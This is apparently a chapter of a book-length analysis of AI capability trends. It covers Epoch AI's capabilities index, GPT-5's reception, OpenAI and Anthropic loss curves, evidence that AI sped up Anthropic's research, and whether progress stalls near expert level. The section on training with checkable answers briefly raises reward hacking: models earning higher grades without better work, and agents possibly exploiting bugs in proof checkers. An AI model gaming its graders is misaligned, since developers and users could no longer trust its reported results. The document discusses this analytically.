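Ordinary tasks have ceilings too. GPT-4, for example, could already write a polite email well. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi recommends Anthropic's November 2026 model for difficult, complex or long tasks but thinks it is not appreciably better than the company's Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

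### Putting models on one scale

Epoch AI built the ECI to get around these ceilings. It collects scores from over 50 benchmarks, some from its own tests and others from developers and public leaderboards. Few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI assumes that each score follows the same kind of S-curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50 percent, and α sets how steeply scores rise around that point. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once, so each benchmark's difficulty is estimated from the results rather than decided in advance. Fitting the scores together also makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

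The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum. It also has no meaningful zero, so a model at 150 isn't "15 percent better" than one at 130. In theory, though, a ten-point gain represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

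Gains on the index grew while MMLU scores flattened. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15 months later and GPT-5 about 14 months after that. According to the blog post's figures, MMLU scores rose three to five points over the first interval and two over the second. Scores on Epoch AI's September 2026 version of the index rose 3.8 points over the first and 20 over the second.

Percentage gains on other indexes are also easy to misread. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines ten evaluations into its Intelligence Index. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 scored 5.7 percent higher than Opus 4.8 on that index, at double the price. On the ECI the gap was about 4.8 points, or four months of progress at the recent rate, although Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 only 12 days earlier. The article also describes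 a rise from 1,890 to 1,932 on an office-work test as a 2.2 percent improvement. But that test uses Elo ratings, as chess does, and only the difference between two Elo ratings matters. By the usual formula, a 42-point lead means judges would prefer the new model's work about 56 percent of the time. Neither percentage improvement helps a buyer decide whether the new model is worth twice the price, which depends on the work.

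The ECI has its own weaknesses. Its equal steps depend on the assumption that every benchmark has an S-curve of the same basic shape. A different shape could stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, which would mostly preserve the order of the models but might make a modest speed-up or slowdown disappear. The set of benchmarks also changes. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 more benchmarks, seven of which feed into the index. People design new benchmarks to separate current models, so the index changes along with the models it measures.

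Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can make their models look more capable than they are by training for particular benchmarks, and that they may choose which results to publish. Epoch AI's own tests reduce the problem of selective publication. A specialised model can also score low despite being excellent in its field. Naam attributes part of the overstatement he sees in popular charts to automatic marking, which favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work.

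### How people received GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman had told reporters that using it was like talking to an expert with a doctorate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" in his newsletter. Within a week the New Yorker published an essay by Cal Newport, *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025).

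Part of the disappointment had little to do with the model's ability. GPT-5 came with software that sent each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons before answering. Altman said this software had failed for part of the first day and made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, and users who liked its manner protested until the company brought it back for paying customers.

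How big the improvement was depends on the model one compares it with. These figures come from Epoch AI's table, where GPT-5 scores 150.

| Earlier OpenAI model | Released | ECI | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 2.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o (last version listed) | November 2024 | 129.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 23.8 |

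People who followed the field closely had been using o3 for months, so for them GPT-5 was a gain of two or three points. By Epoch AI's rough conversion, that means handling tasks about 40 or 50 percent longer, which is a real improvement but hard to notice in a few conversations. They had expected the "5" to bring something like the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

GPT-5 did bring such a leap by other comparisons. Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with those from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found dramatic improvements in both cases on the benchmarks people cared about at the time. In the first paper on its method, Epoch AI put the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 at about a year's average progress among leading models. OpenAI had already delivered most of that step with o1 and o3, and nine models from three companies had held the top ECI score between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If the companies had withheld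 these models, the public would have seen the whole 23.8-point gain in one day.

Most people, however, had been using GPT-4o for free rather than o3, so a gain of some 20 points was in principle available to them overnight. According to Altman, fewer than 1 percent of free users used a reasoning model on a given day before the release, and 7 percent did just after it. The other 93 percent got quick answers, whereas Epoch AI had tested GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. Many of those users probably asked for things that GPT-4o already did well.

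The poor reception is therefore weak evidence about the pace of progress, but it matters for the fifth premise because investors see the same news coverage as the public.

### Smaller steps, closer together

GPT-4 held the top ECI score for 352 days, by Epoch AI's count. In that analysis, which runs to June 2026, no later model led for 100 days, and the typical lead lasted about seven weeks. By then, several companies were competing, and each released updates more often.

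The next table shows the size of these steps, calculated from Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. A record is a score higher than every earlier model's. When a company released two record-breaking models on the same day, only the better one counts.

| Period | New records | Points per record | Days per record | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus (March 2023 to February 2024) | 1 | 0.3 | 352 | 0.3 |
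| Claude 3 Opus to o1 (February to December 2024) | 5 | 3.2 | 58 | 20 |
| o1 to Claude Fable 5 (December 2024 to June 2026) | 11 | 1.8 | 49 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5 | 16 | 2.2 | 52 | 16 |

Between February 2024 and June 2026, the average record added 2.2 points, and a new one came every seven or eight weeks. Counting same-day releases separately gives 21 records averaging 1.7 points, about 40 days apart. GPT-4 had been a much larger step, scoring 8 to 13 points above the three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the same table, or about four to six times the 2.2-point average.

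Progress per year, by contrast, sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the top score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI extended the data back to December 2021 to make this comparison, and warns that its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. In a later analysis, reasoning models improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. METR's time horizon also sped up in 2024, but by 40 percent, compared with 90 percent for Epoch AI's top score. The two measures share some weaknesses, so their agreement supports the finding but isn't independent proof.

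Progress came in uneven steps, even on a scale designed to smooth out the quirks of individual benchmarks. The average gain is 16 points a year counting from Claude 3 Opus, but 11 if the count includes the previous year, when no model clearly beat GPT-4. Two releases, o1-mini and o1, account for over a third of the gain since February 2024.

Some of the records were set by margins too small to trust. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Claude Fable 5 set a record in the September edition of the index, with 162.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7, but in an earlier edition it trailed GPT-5.5 Pro by 161.0 to 161.3. Leaving out such records would make the steps larger and the gaps between them longer, but it would hardly change the rate of improvement per year.

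Big steps still happen. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, just ahead of two models that scored 166. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, fitted before Astra came out, had pointed to about 168. Even so, thezvi thought most everyday users would hardly notice the release of Fable 5.2.

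A week later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, a slightly better and cheaper successor to Gemini 4 Carbon, and Artificial Analysis (2026) said the company was still speeding up its releases. More frequent releases make each one less impressive, even if the yearly pace of improvement stays the same. At 14 points a year, a 28-point improvement takes two years, whether it arrives in two large releases or fourteen small ones.

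## Whether progress slowed after GPT-4

Models improved faster per year after early 2024, but a combined score like the ECI can't show which part of training produced the improvement. The second premise depends on which part it was. If the early models got their easy gains from pretraining, pretraining loss should have fallen more and more slowly after GPT-4, regardless of what developers did to the models after pretraining. Outsiders couldn't check this until November 2026, when Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The next month, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

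### What OpenAI's loss figures show

Pachocki said log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and had fallen below 0.8 for OpenAI's recent models. Kaplan replied with values for four models in between and their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. IT之家 and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) both report these figures. The perplexity column is calculated from the losses.

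| OpenAI model | Released | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| Model behind OpenAI's 2026 mathematics results | in use by November 2026 | 0.76 | 2.14 | |

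A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, so a lower loss means a smaller file. If every model split the text into the same tokens, GPT-4 could store it in about 8 percent less space than GPT-3.5. Compared with GPT-4, the model at 0.76 would need 16 percent less space, but o3 would save less than 1 percent.

OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training, and it already used a similar test set for GPT-4, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Code is repetitive, so these models were in effect choosing between only two or three equally likely tokens at each step. The next word of a novel is much harder to guess. A model could get better at predicting OpenAI's software without getting better at writing a scene between two characters, so the figures are weak evidence of how well it writes prose. Pachocki admits that a test on code is a poor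 measure of how capable early models like GPT-2 were overall, The Free Press Journal reports. Researchers at Google DeepMind also pointed out that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Cotra and Denain at METR plotted OpenAI's losses against release dates and fitted a line with one bend. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.80 would take five years at the first rate and eight and a half months at the second. The second rate is much less certain than the first because it comes from less than a year of releases.

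The slower rate overstates progress in the middle years. At 0.022 a year, loss falls by about 0.09 in four years, but 0.08 of that came from the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. From GPT-4 to o3, released two years later, loss fell by only 0.008. thezvi found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 was the one clear exception. A 2023 prediction that OpenAI's easy pretraining gains were over would have looked right until early 2026.

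Pretraining then improved again. Loss fell nearly twice as much from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 as it had from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Under a scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before, so a larger fall late in the series requires a far larger increase in effective compute. OpenAI achieved that increase, though it took more than three years. Gains required more compute than before, as in the second premise, but they continued.

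How close OpenAI now is to the limit depends on the lowest possible loss for this code, which nobody knows. If it is 0.6, GPT-4 had 0.31 of reducible loss and the model at 0.76 has 0.16, so about half of GPT-4's reducible loss has been eliminated. If it is 0.3, only a quarter has been.

### Gains without a lower loss

OpenAI's models kept getting more capable even though their pretraining loss, by OpenAI's own measure, barely improved. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2 on the ECI and GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, a score of 155.1, a gain of 29 points in under three years.

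Kaplan's figures show the same thing for particular models. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at nearly the same loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost identical losses, and they score 130, 133 and 140. Losses can't be compared between OpenAI and Anthropic, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, but comparisons within each company are sound.

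Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Developers measure pretraining loss before this stage starts, so the figure doesn't reflect any improvement it brings. Suppose a base model solves a hard programming problem in 5 attempts out of 100. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model towards what it did in those five attempts, and after training on enough problems it might succeed in 60 attempts out of 100. If the model had never solved the problem, there would have been no successful attempts to reinforce.

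This last point is behind a disagreement over how far reinforcement learning can go. Pachocki describes it as a way of drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created. On that view, a stalled base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and the gains of 2024 and 2025 would have run out without better pretraining. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as teaching models to solve science problems and write code, and he treats loss as a guide to a model's minimum ability, not its maximum. His figures show that ability can vary by at least 22 points at the same loss. The full range is unknown because OpenAI's pretraining improved again before anyone found its limit.

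GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, because OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length. It beat GPT-4o by 10 points, which suggests that the bigger pretraining run helped, although other parts of the training may also have differed. GPT-4.5 was a commercial disappointment. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found the model worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a result he called "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

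OpenAI also lacked the chips for another increase in training compute as large as the earlier ones. You estimated that it had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Leaked data suggest that it had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips of an older type for 90 to 100 days. The newer chips are about three times as powerful, so a hundredfold larger run of similar length would need around 800,000 of them. In the meantime, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve its models with less compute.

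These limits explain why many people concluded that scaling was over. Stanford's AI100 report, from a long-running study of the field, takes the related view that scaling is meeting limits. OpenAI's loss up to 2025 fits that view, but the fall in 2026 suggests that at least some of the limits were temporary. The magazine Transformer argued in 2025 that companies had only paused pretraining growth, because data centres take time to build and developers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch AI's researchers told the magazine they expected GPT-6 to take more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

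Anthropic's disclosures suggest that compute explains only part of its models' improvement. Their loss fell over time even though, as Faisal notes, most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, far less than outsiders had estimated. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from better methods and data, which outsiders can't measure by counting chips. The finding also weakens forecasts that assume each better model needs a vastly larger training run.

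### Epoch AI's test for a speed-up in 2024

Scores rise even when progress is steady, so a rising score doesn't prove that progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on a coding test called WeirdML V2. Most of the data starts in 2023.

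Epoch AI tried eight curves on each measure. The slowest was a straight line, meaning constant progress, and the fastest would reach infinity at a fixed date. A complicated curve can fit past data well by chance, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted later scores. It fitted the curves to the early models, predicted the scores of models from the following six months and recorded the errors. Then it added one more data point and repeated the process.

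On three of the four measures, a single straight line predicted poorly, and the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. The result held when Epoch AI counted only the main numbered releases, and when it filled in scores day by day so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

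Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the test can't establish how fast progress will be from here. Over two years, a one-time change to a faster steady pace can look the same as a pace that keeps increasing. In 2024, developers also used more reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning and used more computing for each answer. The test can't separate the effects of these changes, although Kaplan's figures rule out a better base model as the main cause of the jump from GPT-4o to o1.

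Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. The test allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

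The exception matters for the book because the three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Writing prose is one of those tasks. OpenAI's loss figures also come from code, so the best evidence against a slowdown comes almost entirely from fields where work is easier to grade than a book chapter.

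### Two more breaks in the trend

Anthropic's models began improving faster around October 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster around February 2026. People often discuss these changes together as signs that AI has started to speed up its own development, but they may have different causes, since the first concerns finished models and the second concerns only pretraining.

For OpenAI, the simplest explanation is that delayed work arrived all at once. In *gw's Shortform*, a collection of short LessWrong posts, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its researchers had accumulated and used its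 increased computing capacity. A second large training run five or six months later would also fit, since outsiders estimate that the biggest runs take three to four months. gw isn't certain of this explanation but thinks METR should have presented it as the default.

If gw is right, the steep slope and the flat stretch before it are part of one trend. Averaged over the period from GPT-4 to November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.04 a year, twice METR's early rate but about a quarter of its later one. The rate of 0.156 a year would then be temporary, and progress would slow again once OpenAI had used up its stock of unapplied research. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, crediting research and compute more than automation, but adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

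The change could also be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Toby Ord has raised this concern about the shape of the graph, which thezvi doubts but considers possible because OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of data.

One known problem is the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. GPT-4o uses a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary than the one OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and thezvi relays a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4's average loss per token is 0.91, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has an average loss of 0.96. A model with a reported loss of 0.904 would then have improved by about 6 percent, although the reported figure would have fallen by less than 1 percent.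 The stall after GPT-4 may therefore have been milder than it looks. This can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

Release dates can also distort the curve. If a company finishes pretraining a model in October and releases it in March, the improvement appears five months late on METR's chart. Several such delays followed by quick releases would make steady improvement look like a stall and then a surge. OpenAI may also have put more code into its training data, which would reduce its models' loss on code faster than on other text.

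As a partial check, Microsoft got OpenAI's permission to test its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's dataset, using the same tokenizer, and measured a loss of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said this was in the same range as the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. It is also far below GPT-4's 0.91 on the same code, which makes an error peculiar to OpenAI's models less likely. The test doesn't show when the improvement happened or whether it extends to other kinds of text. Suleyman suggested that companies with different tokenizers report loss per byte of text instead, which would remove the problem of token length.

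Even if loss really was falling seven times as fast, finished models have not improved at anything close to seven times their earlier rate. OpenAI's best ECI score rose at about 12 points a year from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.2 Pro that December, and at about 15 points a year from then until GPT-6 Astra, which scored just above 166 in Epoch AI's October results. Measured capability therefore grew modestly faster at most. Pachocki would point to the mathematical results that came with the model at 0.76, and the index may miss abilities of that kind. Still, a forecaster shouldn't assume that capability improves seven times as fast because loss falls seven times as fast.

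### Whether AI sped up Anthropic's research

The evidence that AI is accelerating AI research comes mainly from METR's review of Anthropic, published in November. METR's staff examined the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic gave them data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute it used for each, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models. It also let them see interviews and internal forecasts.

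Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that increased use of AI in research could account for about 80 percent of the speed-up, which METR put at roughly twofold. METR's chart shows the faster trend as 29 points a year on Anthropic's version of the ECI, so the earlier pace, from March 2024 to October 2025, was about 15 points a year. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would have advanced by about 18 points a year without it. If the speed-up was only 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's interval, Anthropic would have advanced by less than 20 points a year even with AI's help.

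This surprised people who had followed the subject closely. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026. Earlier in the year, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress greatly. METR saw data that none of these forecasters had, which is a good reason to take its conclusion seriously.

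Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. METR also says in its summary that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

The estimated speed-up depends on which models one counts. thezvi puts it at about 1.9 times with unreleased models included. If only public models count, one could argue that there was a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its larger class of model, and no other change in pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. A jump from making the model bigger is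 a familiar kind of gain, and Anthropic can repeat it only by making a bigger model again. Only the change in pace would be evidence that research had become faster.

Reinforcement learning could explain the change of slope too. In a comment on METR's review, posted on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist separated the top ECI scores by company. The industry's speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. Nostalgebraist suggested that if reasoning and large-scale reinforcement learning caused OpenAI's speed-up, they may also have caused Anthropic's later one. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's.

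Kaplan's figures only partly support this. Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet gained 10 points in about eight months with almost no change in loss, so Anthropic was already getting a lot from post-training by February 2025. But that is 15 points a year, the pace METR's chart implies for the period before the speed-up. Reinforcement learning could have helped Anthropic early on, then helped more once the company spent more on it. METR had Anthropic's figures for that spending and still credited AI assistance with most of the change, but outsiders can't check whether those figures rule out nostalgebraist's explanation.

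Reinforcement learning can't explain the break in OpenAI's loss, because that loss doesn't depend on it. The best-supported explanation is delayed research combined with more computing power, with some help from AI and perhaps some distortion from the measurement. For Anthropic, AI assistance and a late expansion of reinforcement learning are both plausible, and the public evidence isn't enough to choose between them. The explanations lead to different forecasts, because delayed research and a late expansion of reinforcement learning produce one-time gains, like several of the early ones, while AI assistance could grow as the models improve.

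Evidence from everyday work is less encouraging than either company's curves. Naam compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI uses its models internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that the models completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of rapid progress, would predict. Progress therefore fell short of forecasts, but this doesn't show that it slowed from its earlier pace, and four months is a short period. Still, the comparison suggests that part of the measured acceleration has yet to reach the kind of work people want done.

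The companies may also slow down on purpose. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI systems improving themselves. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to push loss below set levels until they can monitor their models better, although he also expects AI could bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as early as 2027. If developers adopt such limits, the loss curve could flatten again even while easy gains remain.

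## Whether progress slows near expert level

Most of the evidence that progress sped up after 2024 comes from programming and mathematics, where a program can mark the work. Many people who expect a long wait for the book hold the broader view that models will be harder to improve as they approach the standard of the best people. Models learn by imitating human writing, but they have few examples of expert work, and even experts struggle to agree on how good such work is. If any of these obstacles is strong enough, the book could take many more releases than the essay did.

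### Learning from people who make mistakes

During pretraining, a model lowers its loss by predicting what a writer wrote, errors included. A chess program trained this way on beginners' games should play like a beginner. Even if it could find the best move, when it expected a beginner to blunder, it would predict the blunder. By the same reasoning, a language model should write about as well as the people whose text it learned from.

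A model can outperform the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on online chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, roughly beginner level. When it played the moves it rated most probable, it performed at about 1,500. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage is expected to score about 95 percent of the points. Beginners make different mistakes, so the most popular move is often better than a typical beginner's choice. If 25 players each find the right move 60 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote finds it about 85 percent of the time. Voting can't correct a mistake that most players share, and a model trained on games between players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them in the same way.

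Yudkowsky (2023), a writer on the dangers of AI, made a different objection in *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators*: predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A chemist may spend a year on experiments and report the result in one line. A model has to predict that line without running the experiments. It also has to predict what judges, nurses and engine designers write, which no single person has to do. Pretraining therefore rewards abilities beyond any one author's. That doesn't guarantee that a model can learn them, and pretraining still doesn't reward it for writing something better than the author did.

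Reinforcement learning can give that credit. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind compared it with imitation by training the same kind of network in two ways. One copy learned to predict the moves of strong human players. The other began with random moves, played against itself and learned from who won. The first copy was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught copy was beating it within a day of training. Imitation holds a model back, at least in Go, but developers of language models no longer rely on imitation alone.

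### Too few experts to learn from

A Go program can practise by playing itself, without any human games. A model has no equivalent way to practise planning an operation or reviewing a grant application, and good examples of this work are scarce and often private.

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng writes that progress got harder once developers had used nearly all the open text on the web. To improve a model in one corner of healthcare or finance, they may have to find or generate a lot of data on it, remove the poor text and paraphrase the rest. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may have to build many simulated environments for it to practise in. Ng's account supports the second premise, because developers have to repeat this work for each new skill, whereas web text covered thousands of subjects at once. He still expects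 piecemeal improvements to keep progress rapid.

Generated data only helps if developers can remove the bad examples. Suppose a model writes a million proofs and one in twenty is correct. A program that checks proofs can pick out the 50,000 correct ones, which gives the developer training data that no expert had to write. If the model instead writes a million treatment plans of the same quality, and no similar program can check them, doctors have to read them all to keep the 950,000 bad plans out of the next model's training data.

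### Training on answers that a program can check

The training that followed OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 works roughly like this:

1. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations with known solutions or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model attempts each problem many times. It picks tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The checking program scores each attempt, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
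4. The training software compares each score with the average for that problem. It makes the tokens in above-average attempts slightly more probable and those in below-average attempts slightly less probable.
5. The improved model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

DeepSeek used this formula to decide how strongly each attempt should count:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's score, m is the average score for the problem and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the rare successes count for more. If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

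DeepSeek tried this on a model, R1-Zero, without first showing it human solutions to imitate. Its score on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 percent to 71 percent during training.

A model can become better than the people it learned from this way because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. The person who sets a problem doesn't have to know how to solve it. If one attempt uses a better method than any in the training text, training makes that method more common, and later attempts build on it. The supply of problems and the quality of the checker then limit the model much more than human skill does.

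The checker has to be hard to fool, because the model learns whatever passes. AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026, including in the software that checks mathematical proofs. The programmer Joachim Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that some people wondered whether an AI agent would exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. He had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but he and others built better checkers.

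No program can check a research plan or a legal strategy in this way. Developers can train a second model to predict the grades that experts would give, but because this grader imitates experts, it may not recognise work that is better than they could judge. The model being trained may also learn to earn higher grades without producing better work. Training on checkable answers therefore overcomes the grading problem only in fields with a reliable checker.

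### Whether machines slowed down at champion level

If human expert level were a natural barrier, machines should have slowed down as they reached it in earlier contests. In 2020, the research group AI Impacts published studies of how long machines took to cross the range of human ability. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, and Go programs took more than 30. In ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, programs took only about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

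The chess and Go figures support part of the case for a long wait, because programs took decades to go from beginner to champion. But the figures don't show that programs slowed down as they neared champion level. Another AI Impacts study followed the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and found mostly regular progress, with one notable jump in 2008. During that time, Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Deep Fritz beat his successor Vladimir Kramnik in 2006.

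Go programs passed the best players much faster. DeepMind rated the version of AlphaGo that beat a European champion in October 2015 at 3,144, and the one that beat Lee Sedol, among the strongest players in the world, at 3,739 five months later. The version that beat leading professionals online around the end of 2016 had a rating of 4,858. Ratings rose by about 120 points a month before the Lee match and about 110 a month after it. They rely heavily on games between programs, which may exaggerate the gains, but they show no sign of a barrier at champion level.

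On ImageNet, by contrast, progress seems to have slowed after programs passed the human error rate. A program fails on a photograph if the right label is not among its five guesses, and a person who had practised the task failed on 5.1 percent. The best program in the annual contest failed on 16.4 percent in 2012, 11.7 percent in 2013, 6.7 percent in 2014, 3.6 percent in 2015, 3.0 percent in 2016 and 2.3 percent in 2017. The error rate fell by 46 percent in 2015, the year it passed the human figure, then by 16 percent in 2016 and 25 percent in 2017.

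One possible reason is that people wrote the labels. A program that disagrees with the ImageNet labellers loses marks even when it is right, whereas whether a chess position is winning doesn't depend on human judgement. Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, collected more careful labels and found that newer programs had improved much less than the original labels suggested. Some of the apparent progress had come from learning the labellers' habits. Of the three contests, only ImageNet used human opinion as the standard, and only ImageNet slowed near human level, though three cases are too few to prove a rule.

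### Mathematics from 2025 to 2026

Language models have since passed through the expert range in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. The hardest, in Tier 4, are research-level. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that the best model scored about 5 percent when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra now scored 97.6 percent. Astra then solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

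The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI corrected errors affecting 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and the version it published in June 2026 has 43 Tier 4 problems, down from 50. The corrections can explain only a little of the rise. If 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model scoring 5 percent would still have solved only about 9 percent of the others. The 14-month climb is a poor measure of how quickly ability grew, because test scores follow an S-curve, but models did not stall at the level that professional mathematicians had chosen as very hard.

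Open problems are a harder test than problems written for a benchmark, because nobody knows the answers yet. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes what the mathematician Johannes Schmitt considered the first case of a model solving one unaided, about a year before the largest results. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* covers the later results. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known question. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In October it released 706 results at once.

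On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859. It states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has a real part of 1/2. The zeros describe how prime numbers are distributed.

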